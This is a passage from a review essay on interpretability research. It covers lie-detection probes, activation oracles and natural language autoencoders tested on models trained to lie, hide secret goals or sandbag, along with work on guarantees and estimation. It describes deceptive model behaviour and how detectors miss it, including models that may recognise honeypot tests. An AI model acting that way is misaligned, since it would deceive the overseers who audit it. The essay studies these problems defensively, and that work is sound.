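| Linear probe, or a similar classifier, on activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Similar probe on activity as the model replies to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
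| Classifier using the model's replies to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The probe on activity during the answer did badly on the gender secret even when a prompt had supplied it, so its poor performance was at least partly due to this kind of lie. The probe on the "did you lie?" reply still scored 0.85 in that test, which suggests that training the lie into the model had weakened this probe. A language model that read each organism's written reasoning scored 0.82 on trained lies, but the comparison favored it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the secret.

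They had done this to address a problem with the labels. A model that learns to deny something may come to believe its denial, or repeat it as a reflex, and neither would be a lie under their definition. They examined seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models in most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. When a detector fails on such a model, the label may be wrong rather than the detector.

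A detector's score also depends on where researchers set its threshold. Cooney and colleagues found an error in the threshold code of a well-known 2025 study. Correcting it cut the share of lies that study's probe caught from at least 96% to 73%. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by AI agents, which means the probe has a 97.9% chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one. But the probe caught 57% of cases when false alarms were limited to 2%, and only 19% when they were limited to 1%.

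Probes may fail even when the kind of lie stays the same. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a change of writing style alone reduced the performance of conventionally trained probes to chance on a 27-billion-parameter model.

#### Broader training data

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported much better results. The researchers trained probes, some of which combined information from many tokens and layers, on up to about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. The lies in the training examples contradicted a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation. The researchers then tested the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text alone.

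Seven of Hollinsworth and colleagues' eight model organisms with hidden goals came from Cooney and colleagues' study. The probes reached an AUROC of between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight, and did somewhat worse on the two models with gender secrets, at 0.81 and 0.83. In the earlier study, both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75 on trained lies. The comparison isn't exact, partly because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only the lies that a separate monitor could detect from the model's reasoning.

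They also controlled for surface wording, using a test that a detector looking for a phrase would have failed. Two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. With the written reasoning removed, the conversations had the same structure, and a probe still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995.

The remaining failure was on a model that secretly did badly on math questions, where the probe scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked. When they included an example of the behavior in the conversation, the score rose to 0.93. That supports their explanation, but it also shows how hard it is to tell whether a low score means the probe is bad or the labels are wrong.

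These results support the critics' approach, because researchers improved a fragile method with broader data and a harder test, without first working out how models lie. The probes may not have been necessary in these cases. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully, and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. Across the eight models, this simple method had a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

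### Activation oracles

A probe tests for one thing that researchers chose in advance, while an activation oracle is a language model that can answer, in ordinary words, many questions about another model's internal activity.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, record the activity of the model under study and insert it into the oracle's prompt at placeholder tokens. If $v$ is the recorded activity and $h$ is the oracle's own activity at the placeholder, the oracle continues with

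$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}.$$

The formula rescales the recorded activity to match the size of the oracle's own activity, then adds the two. The rest of the prompt is an ordinary question, such as whether the text has a positive tone.

The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions given to the other model, such as what tone to use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest, the oracle has to predict the words just before or after the recorded activity.

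Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets that did not appear in the text. In one game, a model gives hints about a word it must never output. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. The oracles matched or beat the best competing method of any kind on three of four such tasks.

The result is better evidence of usefulness than of understanding. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle doesn't show the mechanism behind its answer. It also often guesses wrong, and because nobody trained it to express uncertainty, it tends to answer even when it has little evidence.

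#### Reading the activity or the nearby text

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports less success on more ordinary problems. Nanda and a colleague supervised the project, so advocates of task-grounded research were questioning a tool that had done well on tasks.

Almost half of the oracle's answers were too vague to be informative, and some of the specific ones were nonsense. When a model was working out ways to arrange plates in a circle, the oracle's answer described it as thinking about the letters in "BANANA". When a model was counting ice cubes in a frying pan, the answer mentioned eggs laid by hens.

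The researchers suspected that some of the correct answers came from text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near the recorded activity and paraphrases them. Someone could do that just by reading the text, without looking inside the model. To test for this, they gave a model either a complete puzzle or one missing essential information, made it write the same short passage for both versions, and recorded its activity during that passage. An oracle that could tell whether the model lacked information should have answered differently for the two versions, but the oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 cases.

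Some results were encouraging. When the researchers steered a model very slightly toward the idea of pirates, the oracle detected the steering before it visibly changed the model's writing. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to reduce the problems by using better training conversations and activity from several layers and tokens, so the current failures may not be permanent.

### Natural language autoencoders

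An oracle needs training examples with known answers. A natural language autoencoder avoids this need by learning to describe activity well enough for another model to rebuild it from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes this as replacing the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder with ordinary English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic use two language models based on the one they want to study. The verbalizer turns activity $h$ into a description $z$, and the reconstructor turns $z$ back into an estimate $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the average squared error between $h$ and $\hat{h}$. Their usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

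$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activity. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

At first the verbalizer produces nonsense, because it has never seen internal activity in place of a word. So the researchers first train both models on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each point. This brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

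#### Why they describe things that are not there

This training doesn't reward a description for being true. If a text is about the records of a Korean dynasty, the verbalizer may falsely claim that the text cites a particular chronicle. The false detail can still help the reconstructor because it points to roughly the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions, removing false claims related to the text hurt reconstruction more than removing unrelated ones. Removing true claims hurt it most, though the differences were noisy.

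During training, reconstruction improved while the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat and the writing got worse. The descriptions also became more informative on five separate tests, though sometimes only slightly. The reconstruction score therefore tracks something useful, but a rising score doesn't mean individual claims are becoming more reliable.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, identify a weakness in the score itself. Two descriptions may fit quite different ranges of possible activity that have the same average. The best single guess is then the same for both, so both get the same score under the usual reward. The paper's alternative accounts for the whole range, and it slowed the growth of false claims in three model families.

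A more serious concern is that the verbalizer is itself a capable language model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, quoted in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, warn that it could infer more than the activity supports and describe structure that does not exist. Researchers can check its claims about the text by reading the text, but they have no such check for its claims about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for themes that recur over several tokens and confirming them with another method.

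They followed this advice when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred its user was really a Russian speaker well before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and they found examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. The descriptions were useful because they led to a cause that people could verify.

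Text inversion doesn't explain all of the method's success either. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied a verbalizer to models hiding different secret words. The same text produced different descriptions depending on which model processed it. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues used the verbalizer to describe the difference in activity between each secret-keeping model and the original, and recovered the secret word for most of them.

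#### The hidden-objective game without its shortcut

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also reused the game about reward-model biases. They trained a natural language autoencoder and an SAE on general text that did not mention the invented Oxford paper, then gave both to an AI investigator that could not search the model's training data.

Investigators using the natural language autoencoder could find the hidden motive, which earlier tools had not reliably revealed without the training data. In a typical successful run, the investigator noticed chocolate in a recipe and then found a description of it as a known reward-model bias. The SAE did not help because it had features for individual biases, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connected them.

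The autoencoder had some advantages. It started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it contained traces of the secret, although a real auditor could also start from a copy. Its success depended on the choice of layer, since a version trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had also adapted an earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model.

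When investigators could search just the early training documents, the search worked well by itself and the autoencoder was almost a distraction. The autoencoder was most useful when this easy search was unavailable.

### Whether deeper methods would have done better

Strong evidence shows that tasks can reward shallow methods. Probes that looked excellent at detecting lies models were prompted to tell did little better than chance on lies models were trained to tell, and searching the training data helped a great deal in a game meant to test understanding. These results do not, by themselves, show that deeper methods would have served the real goal better.

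To support the second claim, a method must reflect how the model works and succeed where the shallow method fails. Sparse autoencoders were an early candidate, but they generalized worse than linear probes on harmful prompts. On the hardest models in AuditBench, black-box tools lost most of their advantage, but white-box tools still did not outperform them.

The second hidden-objective game is more encouraging, since looking inside the model revealed something that conversation alone had not reliably revealed. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a separate auditing game in which access to inputs and outputs was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Both results support giving auditors access to a model's internals, but they do not show that auditors need to understand its mechanisms, because a natural language autoencoder is about as opaque as the model it describes.

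None of these studies tested a lie detector built from a traced mechanism for lying, so the second detector in the invented example, with its steady 80%, has no real counterpart among them. Defenders can say this is why the field needs more basic research. That is a reasonable argument for looking for such a mechanism, but it isn't evidence that a detector based on it would work.

Cooney and colleagues' experiment already includes most of what a fair test needs. Researchers could use only prompted lies to build two detectors, one based on a mechanism and the other on a simple probe, and then test both unchanged on trained lies. If the mechanism-based detector did worse than the probe on prompted lies but better on trained ones, that would be the reversal that the defenders' argument implies.

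## Whether only full reverse engineering can give strong guarantees

Even if a mechanism-based lie detector passed that test, researchers would know only that it catches two kinds of lie. Some defenders of full reverse engineering want the stronger assurance that a model has no hidden way of deceiving people. They think partial methods can never provide this, because the deception might be in whatever those methods leave unexplained.

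### Three kinds of guarantee

The word "guarantee" covers several things in this debate. The strictest is a proof about every input, which shows that the network's output always has a certain property. An average guarantee is weaker. It says that the network scores at least $b$ on average over a specified range of inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[f(x, M(x))\right] \ge b,$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $f$ scores that output, and $D$ describes how often each input comes up. Researchers may prove such a bound or only estimate the average.

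A guarantee about average performance doesn't rule out rare disasters. A model proven right on at least 99.99% of a million equally likely inputs could still fail on 100 of them. The proof also doesn't cover inputs outside the specified range.

People who worry about deception usually want good reason to believe that the network contains no mechanism of a certain kind, such as one for lying when nobody can check. This is harder to support than the claim that such a mechanism exists, because researchers can establish existence by finding one example, but to show that there is none, they need to say something about every part of the network.

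An explanation could reproduce 99.9999% of a model's answers and still leave out a hidden mechanism that becomes active on one input in a million. Robert Wiblin raised this worry in a July 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, when he asked whether deception might be in the 10% of a model that researchers don't understand, or even in the last 1%.

Nanda described a case in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit seemed to have replaced the old fact, since the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But if a question mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model could also answer Rome. The edit had apparently added the new fact so strongly that it affected unrelated answers, while leaving the old fact in place. Nanda thinks methods for making models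 forget dangerous knowledge have the same weakness, because someone with full control of the model can often undo the suppression. A company that wants to release a model with no knowledge of bioweapons needs to show that the knowledge is absent, which it can't do just by checking what the model says.

A proof that a model never produces a bad output on any input would remove the need to show that it has no deceptive mechanism, since a mechanism that can never cause a bad output does no harm. But the proof needs an exact definition of a bad output, which is very hard to write for deception.

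### The case for complete understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Leo Gao gives two reasons for pursuing full understanding rather than settling for partial methods. One is that it would help with debugging. A programmer can look for a bug by making the program print messages at a few points, but each message reveals little, and together they may mislead. A debugger lets the programmer inspect the running program directly and can expose several false assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding a network's mechanisms to help in the same way, especially when rival explanations predict the same behavior, as they might if a model is scheming.

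Gao's other reason is that future models will probably be very different from today's. He compares using safety methods that nobody understands to fixing a program by changing settings until it works again, a fix that could fail at any time. Researchers who know why a method works have a better chance of seeing what would break it.

These are good reasons to study mechanisms, but neither requires a complete account. A programmer can fix a bug without understanding the whole program, and researchers can know why a safety method works while knowing little about the rest of the network. Gao does not promise proof either. He says that understanding makes a method more likely to last, or at least to give some warning before it fails, and he accepts that full understanding may be impossible.

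A commenter on Gao's post argues more directly that there is a limit to how well partial methods can work. Many of them find a signal of bad behavior and then use it to choose or train models, which favors models whose bad behavior doesn't set off the signal. If ten candidate models are deceptive and a probe catches nine, discarding those nine leaves the one that evades the probe. The commenter thinks full understanding could raise this limit because it would let developers correct the cause of the problem and may be harder for a model to evade. Another commenter warns that a model might encrypt its thoughts. A complete account of the network would have to include the step that decodes them, which a partial method could easily miss. Nobody fully understands a large model yet, so these claims haven't been tested on one.

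Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people struggle to rule out dangerous behavior because they cannot see what happens inside a model. He hopes that looking inside might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which they can now find only by trial and error.

But Amodei's goal is a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, and Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Such a test would be very valuable, but it would not establish that a model has no problems left. Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of them.

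### A proof about a very small network

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether reverse engineering can help prove anything about a network. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one attention head and about 8,300 weights, and each was trained from a different random starting point. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

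Each network's attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, then copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. If the inputs are 42, 30, 30 and 30, nearly all the weight goes to 42. If they are 42, 41, 41 and 41, 42 gets only $3.4/(3.4+3)$, or about 53%, and the rest goes to the 41s.

The most obvious way to prove how accurate a network is is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. It is manageable when the input is a list of four numbers with 64 possible values each, since there are only $64^4$ such lists, or about 16.8 million. But there are $64^{10}$ lists of ten such numbers, or about $10^{18}$, and a language model can receive vastly more inputs than that.

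Knowledge of the mechanism shortens the proof. The order of the numbers hardly affects these networks' output, and the head's output is a weighted average of what it attends to. Gross and colleagues used these facts to show that a network's success on simple inputs guarantees its success on mixtures of them. For the input 5, 20, 42, 17, they only needed to check inputs that end in 17, have 42 as the largest number and use at most one other number from the list, such as 5, 5, 42, 17 and 20, 20, 42, 17. This reduces the number of cases from the order of $64^4$ to the order of $64^3$. Because they could also reuse intermediate results, the calculation took about four million times fewer arithmetic operations.

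They shortened the proof further by relying more on their description of the mechanism, but the guarantees got weaker:

| What the proof does | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Checks only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also simplifies the path that bypasses the attention head | 2 million | 63.3% |
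| Does the same with a cruder limit on the leftover error | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The networks are the same in every row. The guarantee weakens because a proof must cover the worst case for whatever it does not explain. In what they call pessimal ablation, Gross and colleagues consider the values of the unexplained parts that would most reduce the network's performance, whereas an ordinary ablation might set those parts to average values.

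Small errors can then add up to a large one. In these networks, one pattern, about 620 times as strong as the next, accounts for almost all of how attention depends on the numbers. The pattern comes from multiplying four matrices (grids of numbers). Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way. The error they calculated was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

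As a rough illustration, suppose a calculation has 100 steps and each may be off by 1%. If every error pushes the result upward, it can be too large by a factor of $1.01^{100} \approx 2.7$. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the result is typically off by only about 10%. A proof has to allow for the factor of 2.7 unless it can show that the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

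The study gives defenders some support, because proofs that used more knowledge of the mechanism tended to be shorter. For some types of proof, the guarantee was also tighter for networks that fitted the researchers' description more closely, though the relationship was fairly loose. But the researchers tried 102 proof strategies and still could not do much to shorten the part about copying, apparently because they did not understand how the network copies 64 different numbers using only 32 internal values. Even with the 95.3% guarantee, the network might be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs.

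The later paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses these proofs for a more modest purpose, to grade explanations, because a good explanation should lead to a tight bound through a short calculation. Researchers could use the grades to compare two explanations of a small network without expecting either to certify a large one.

### Replacing proofs with estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that studies the theory of AI safety, funded Gross and colleagues' project but doubts that proofs can work for large networks. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), ARC explains that this is because a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, mathematicians expect 0 to make up a tenth of the digits of π because they know of no reason for any digit to be more common, but a proof seemed out of reach when ARC was writing.

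ARC wants to allow similar reasoning about networks. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess by treating parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection, and new evidence can overturn that guess. ARC tried this on the networks that find the largest number, approximating the leftover errors instead of assuming the worst. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

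ARC judges an explanation by adding up how much coincidence it involves, measured in bits. One bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing heads. In ARC's example, a circuit of logic gates outputs TRUE for all $2^8 = 256$ combinations of its eight on/off inputs. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss and adds one bit, for a total of 256 bits.

Someone might then notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying this takes 1 bit, since it could have been an AND gate, and leaves $256 \log_2(4/3) \approx 106$ bits of surprise, for a total of about 107. A closer look shows that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so on every input one of them outputs TRUE. That explanation takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise.

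The example also shows the risk of missing structure. Before anyone compared the two halves, the best guess was that the circuit would output TRUE about 75% of the time, but it always outputs TRUE. A deceptive model may likewise contain structure that nobody has noticed. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search will find it, and wants an algorithm to build the explanation during training so that it can account for any backdoors. A claim that a model has no backdoors would then be only as reliable as the search.

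In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC describes how such estimates might prevent catastrophes. Suppose that an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is $(10^{-6})^3 = 10^{-18}$. Someone testing random inputs would need about $10^{18}$ tries to estimate that chance, while someone who knew the structure could estimate the three chances separately with about three million tries.

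This calculation is dangerous because it assumes that the three conditions are independent. If a hidden trigger makes all three hold together once in a billion inputs, a catastrophe is about a billion times more likely than estimated. ARC also needs a detector to decide which outputs are catastrophic, and it acknowledges that a sufficiently clever model could fool one built from other AI systems. Even a perfect estimate of how often the detector flags an output might then be a poor estimate of how often the model does harm. ARC has a separate plan for this problem.

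ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that an estimate based on a network's structure can do at least as well as random testing. If a network's output has variance $\sigma^2$, averaging $N$ random runs gives an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/N$. ARC thinks every network has an explanation, not much larger than the network itself, that lets an algorithm achieve at most this error in about the time that $N$ runs would take. Because an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires the estimates to be good on average across many randomly chosen situations.

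The explanation does not have to make sense to a human. ARC thinks that it might be as large as the network and just as hard to read, and that an algorithm would have to use it. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, raises the possibility of using the principle as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. ARC is less sure that its approach counts as interpretability.

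### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

In January 2026, after the argument between the DeepMind team and supporters of full understanding, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC thinks these supporters have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much into partly understanding very complex ones.

The networks ARC has studied longest take a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest. One of them has 10 parameters and handles lists of two numbers. ARC worked out where its behavior changes from one simple rule to another and calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation is about 40 bits long, and ARC considers it a full understanding. Another network, with 32 parameters, handles lists of three numbers and is right 98.5%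 of the time. ARC more or less understands that one too, and can estimate its accuracy about as efficiently as random testing can.

A third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what several of its 16 neurons do. One tracks the largest number so far, ignoring the most recent, and others track the largest number with a different position left out. The researchers used this idea to build a better network by hand, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy. But most of the 11 remaining neurons in the original have too many connections to explain in the same way, and ARC could not use what it knew to estimate the network's accuracy well. ARC would consider an estimate that matched random testing a major breakthrough.

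Readers who took up the challenge soon described more of the network, including neurons that together track the two largest numbers and how long ago the largest appeared. Describing the neurons is a useful step, but the challenge is to estimate the network's accuracy.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to reverse engineer. Gross and colleagues' networks have about 19 times as many parameters as this one, but their mechanism is much simpler. A language model may contain many parts that are easy to explain, but a guarantee about the whole model depends on the hard parts too.

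#### Progress on untrained networks

In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success in estimating a network's average output over random inputs without running the network. It studied untrained multilayer perceptrons, a basic type of neural network, with random weights.

The method uses a statistical description of the activity in one layer to calculate a description of the activity in the next. For example, if a neuron receives inputs from a standard normal distribution and turns the negative ones into zero, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.40$, which can be calculated without running the neuron. In a whole network, the activity is only approximately normal, so the method also tracks small departures from that distribution.

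For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than random testing across a very wide range of computing budgets, and sometimes matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. In some cases it also gave fairly good estimates for events 100 times rarer than any that random testing could be expected to find with similar computation. ARC hopes eventually to train models on such estimates, so that training can account for dangerous events that never appear in the training examples.

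But a network with random weights has not learned to deceive, and training can create structure that the current method doesn't track. The method also becomes less accurate as networks get deeper. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), still makes the bold conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match any other kind if the algorithm is given information about how training selected the network's weights. If that is true, researchers could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

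ARC then invited others to improve the method through a contest on the platform AIcrowd. ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid random sampling entirely. But in Phase 1, which used 32-layer networks, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For Phase 2, which closed to entries on 17 October 2026, the organizers chose wider networks with 16 layers to give methods like ARC's a better chance. Better methods may exist, but sampling is evidently hard to beat, even on untrained networks.

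### Complexity and self-repair

In the top comment under Gao's post, a reader doubts that complete human understanding of a model is possible. If complete understanding means that one person could answer any question about the model, the reader thinks nobody could achieve it, because a capable model contains too much detail about the world for anyone to hold in mind. Supporters could require only that a person be able to answer any particular question given enough time. The reader replies that, to give a perfect answer, the person would still have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it.

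ARC's approach would avoid the limits of human memory because an algorithm would use the explanation. The approach would still have to find anything that might overturn an answer, and people would have to trust the algorithm.

Supporters could also settle for answers that are imperfect but much more reliable than those from partial methods. The commenter used to be more optimistic about getting such answers, but says that self-repair and negative heads make this hard in practice. Self-repair means that when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts compensate. Negative heads are attention heads that reduce the probability of the answer the rest of the network favors.

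Suppose one attention head adds 10 units of support for an answer, and a backup head adds 7 units only when the first is missing. Disabling the first head lowers the support by 3 units, so it looks unimportant. Disabling the backup alone changes nothing. To see what both do, researchers have to disable them together, but a network with 1,000 components has almost 500,000 pairs and over 166 million groups of three. This is mainly a problem for ablation, since someone who could read the mechanism from the weights might spot the backup directly, but researchers usually use ablation to check their explanations too.

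Another commenter, a mathematician, asks whether a model's inputs might fall into many small regions, each with its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. Local explanations could still support a guarantee if the regions covered every input. But nobody can list in advance everything that people will ask a chatbot, and a hidden mechanism could be active on inputs that no explanation covers.

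Nanda told Wiblin that people should not expect near-certainty from any field of safety research, including interpretability. He thinks a moderately reliable way to find deceptive models would be very helpful, and he wants to combine interpretability with other safeguards.

The value of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Three safeguards that each miss 20% of deceptive models would together miss 0.8% if their failures were independent, but 20% if the same trick defeated all three. A model that recognizes tests might fool several safeguards at once. Defenders of deeper understanding can reasonably answer that to tell whether the safeguards share a weakness, researchers need to know why each one works.

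The disagreement may be smaller than it sounds. The leading commenter likes most of the research that supporters of full understanding propose and wants it to continue alongside other approaches, partly because it seems more likely to apply to very different future systems. The commenter mainly objects to justifying this research by the value of a goal that is probably impossible.

### Other routes to a guarantee

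Some guarantees do not require reverse engineering. Gross and colleagues proved the exact accuracy of their networks by running them on every input, which required no understanding of how the networks worked. For larger networks, researchers can use automatic verifiers to prove some properties, typically that no slight change to an input will alter the network's answer. Gross and colleagues note that such proofs tend to rely on the network's architecture and do not reverse engineer what it has learned. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that several verifiers settled some benchmark questions in under a second.

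A proof of this kind covers every input in a small region, so within that region it is stronger than a guarantee about average behavior. But someone has to choose the region and state the property exactly. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* calls verification an important part of safety work but warns against overstating how much it can solve.

Random testing can provide an average guarantee. If a model passes $N$ independent random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about $3/N$. After a million tests, that limit is 3 in a million, which still allows 3,000 failures a day if the model answers a billion questions a day. The calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. ARC wants estimates based on a model's internals partly because a highly intelligent system may recognize honeypot tests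 and avoid misbehaving in them.

The claim that only full reverse engineering can give strong guarantees is most plausible when the guarantee is that something is absent. Neither random testing nor a proof about a small region can show that a large model has no mechanism for deception. But even for this kind of guarantee, ARC is looking for a complete account that humans may be unable to read. If that worked, people could have the assurance they want without the human understanding that is the usual goal of full reverse engineering.

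Even if only full reverse engineering could provide this assurance, it might still fail to do so. The argument from guarantees is about how valuable success would be, but whether to assign the next researcher to this work also depends on how likely success is. Gao thinks success would be valuable enough to justify the risk, and expects lessons from small networks to help with larger ones. But the largest *AlgZoo* network that ARC thinks it more or less understands has 32 parameters.

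Full reverse engineering could also take many years. One commenter who supports Gao says "promising" should mean that an agenda could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Some of that help is already possible. ARC encouraged contestants to use language models, since some of its core problems now have clear scores. In April 2025 Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within 5 to 10 years, but he thought extremely capable AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both estimates are about right, developers will have to rely on partial methods for several years, even if full understanding is eventually achieved.

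## Whether reverse engineering can measure its own progress

Despite ARC's difficulty with a network of 432 parameters, supporters of reverse engineering could still make a good case for continuing if they could show steady progress, and Leo Gao thinks they can. He argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the field has surprisingly good ways to measure its work, even without an exact definition of full understanding. He points out that AI companies have improved their models rapidly, although artificial general intelligence is just as hard to define. If he is right, researchers can tell good explanations from bad ones without a practical task.

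### Two tests of an explanation

In Gao's first test, a researcher explains when a feature is active, uses the explanation to predict the feature's activity on new text, and replaces the real values in the model with the predicted ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters about the feature. This test is harder to pass than the one that features from random transformers passed, because poorly predicting how strongly the feature is active can worsen the model's performance.

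The second test, which the quotation-mark study used, is to remove everything outside a claimed circuit and check whether the behavior survives. But a network can't run with missing values, so researchers have to replace a removed component's activity with something else, and the result depends heavily on the replacement.

In a hypothetical example, a circuit favors the right answer by 4 units. Outside the circuit, component A adds an amount between −10 and 10, with every amount equally likely, and component B subtracts whatever A adds, so the two cancel on ordinary text.

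| What happens to A and B | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Both take their average value, which is zero | The answer is always right |
| Each takes its value from a different random text | They no longer cancel, and the answer is wrong 32% of the time |
| An adversary removes whichever one does more damage | The answer is wrong 60% of the time |

The circuit is the same in every row. Averages don't show that A and B each have a large effect, while the adversary exploits an imbalance that never occurs on ordinary text. The choice of texts to average also matters. Averaging over sentences very similar to the test sentences preserves whatever they have in common, so the removed components may still be helping.

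Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, is one of the stricter tests. Researchers must be able to replace any component they call irrelevant with its value on random text, as in the second row, and to swap any two values they say mean the same thing. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits for sparse models don't fully meet either requirement. They defend using averages partly on the grounds that an unnatural value should usually make a circuit look worse, not better.

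Gao says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can think of. The compact proofs had a similar problem, guaranteeing almost nothing once they allowed for the worst possible errors. Gao takes the zero scores as evidence that the field has plenty of room to improve, and thinks progress means passing gradually stronger tests. He also sees an incentive problem, since few researchers want to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than an older one.

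If every method scores zero on a test, the test cannot show which method is better. Researchers then have to compare methods on weaker tests, which a wrong explanation can pass more easily.

### The 2022 circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), an early landmark in this work, already showed the problem. It studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, picks the right name to end a sentence. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model prefers the right name 99.3% of the time on such sentences. The researchers traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, others shift attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

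The researchers replaced the output of each attention head outside this circuit with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name, but a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of heads scored about as well.

Some of the missing heads were backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name, the model's preference shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. The researchers therefore also tested the circuit's completeness by disabling the same heads in both the circuit and the full model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found sets of heads for which they differed by as much as 87% of the model's original preference.

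The circuit also leaves out the MLPs, the layers of neurons between the attention layers, although the model can't do the task without them.

Even this incomplete account produced a correct prediction. If the model detects the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while the rate was 0.4% with an extra mention of John. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

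### Smaller circuits in sparse models

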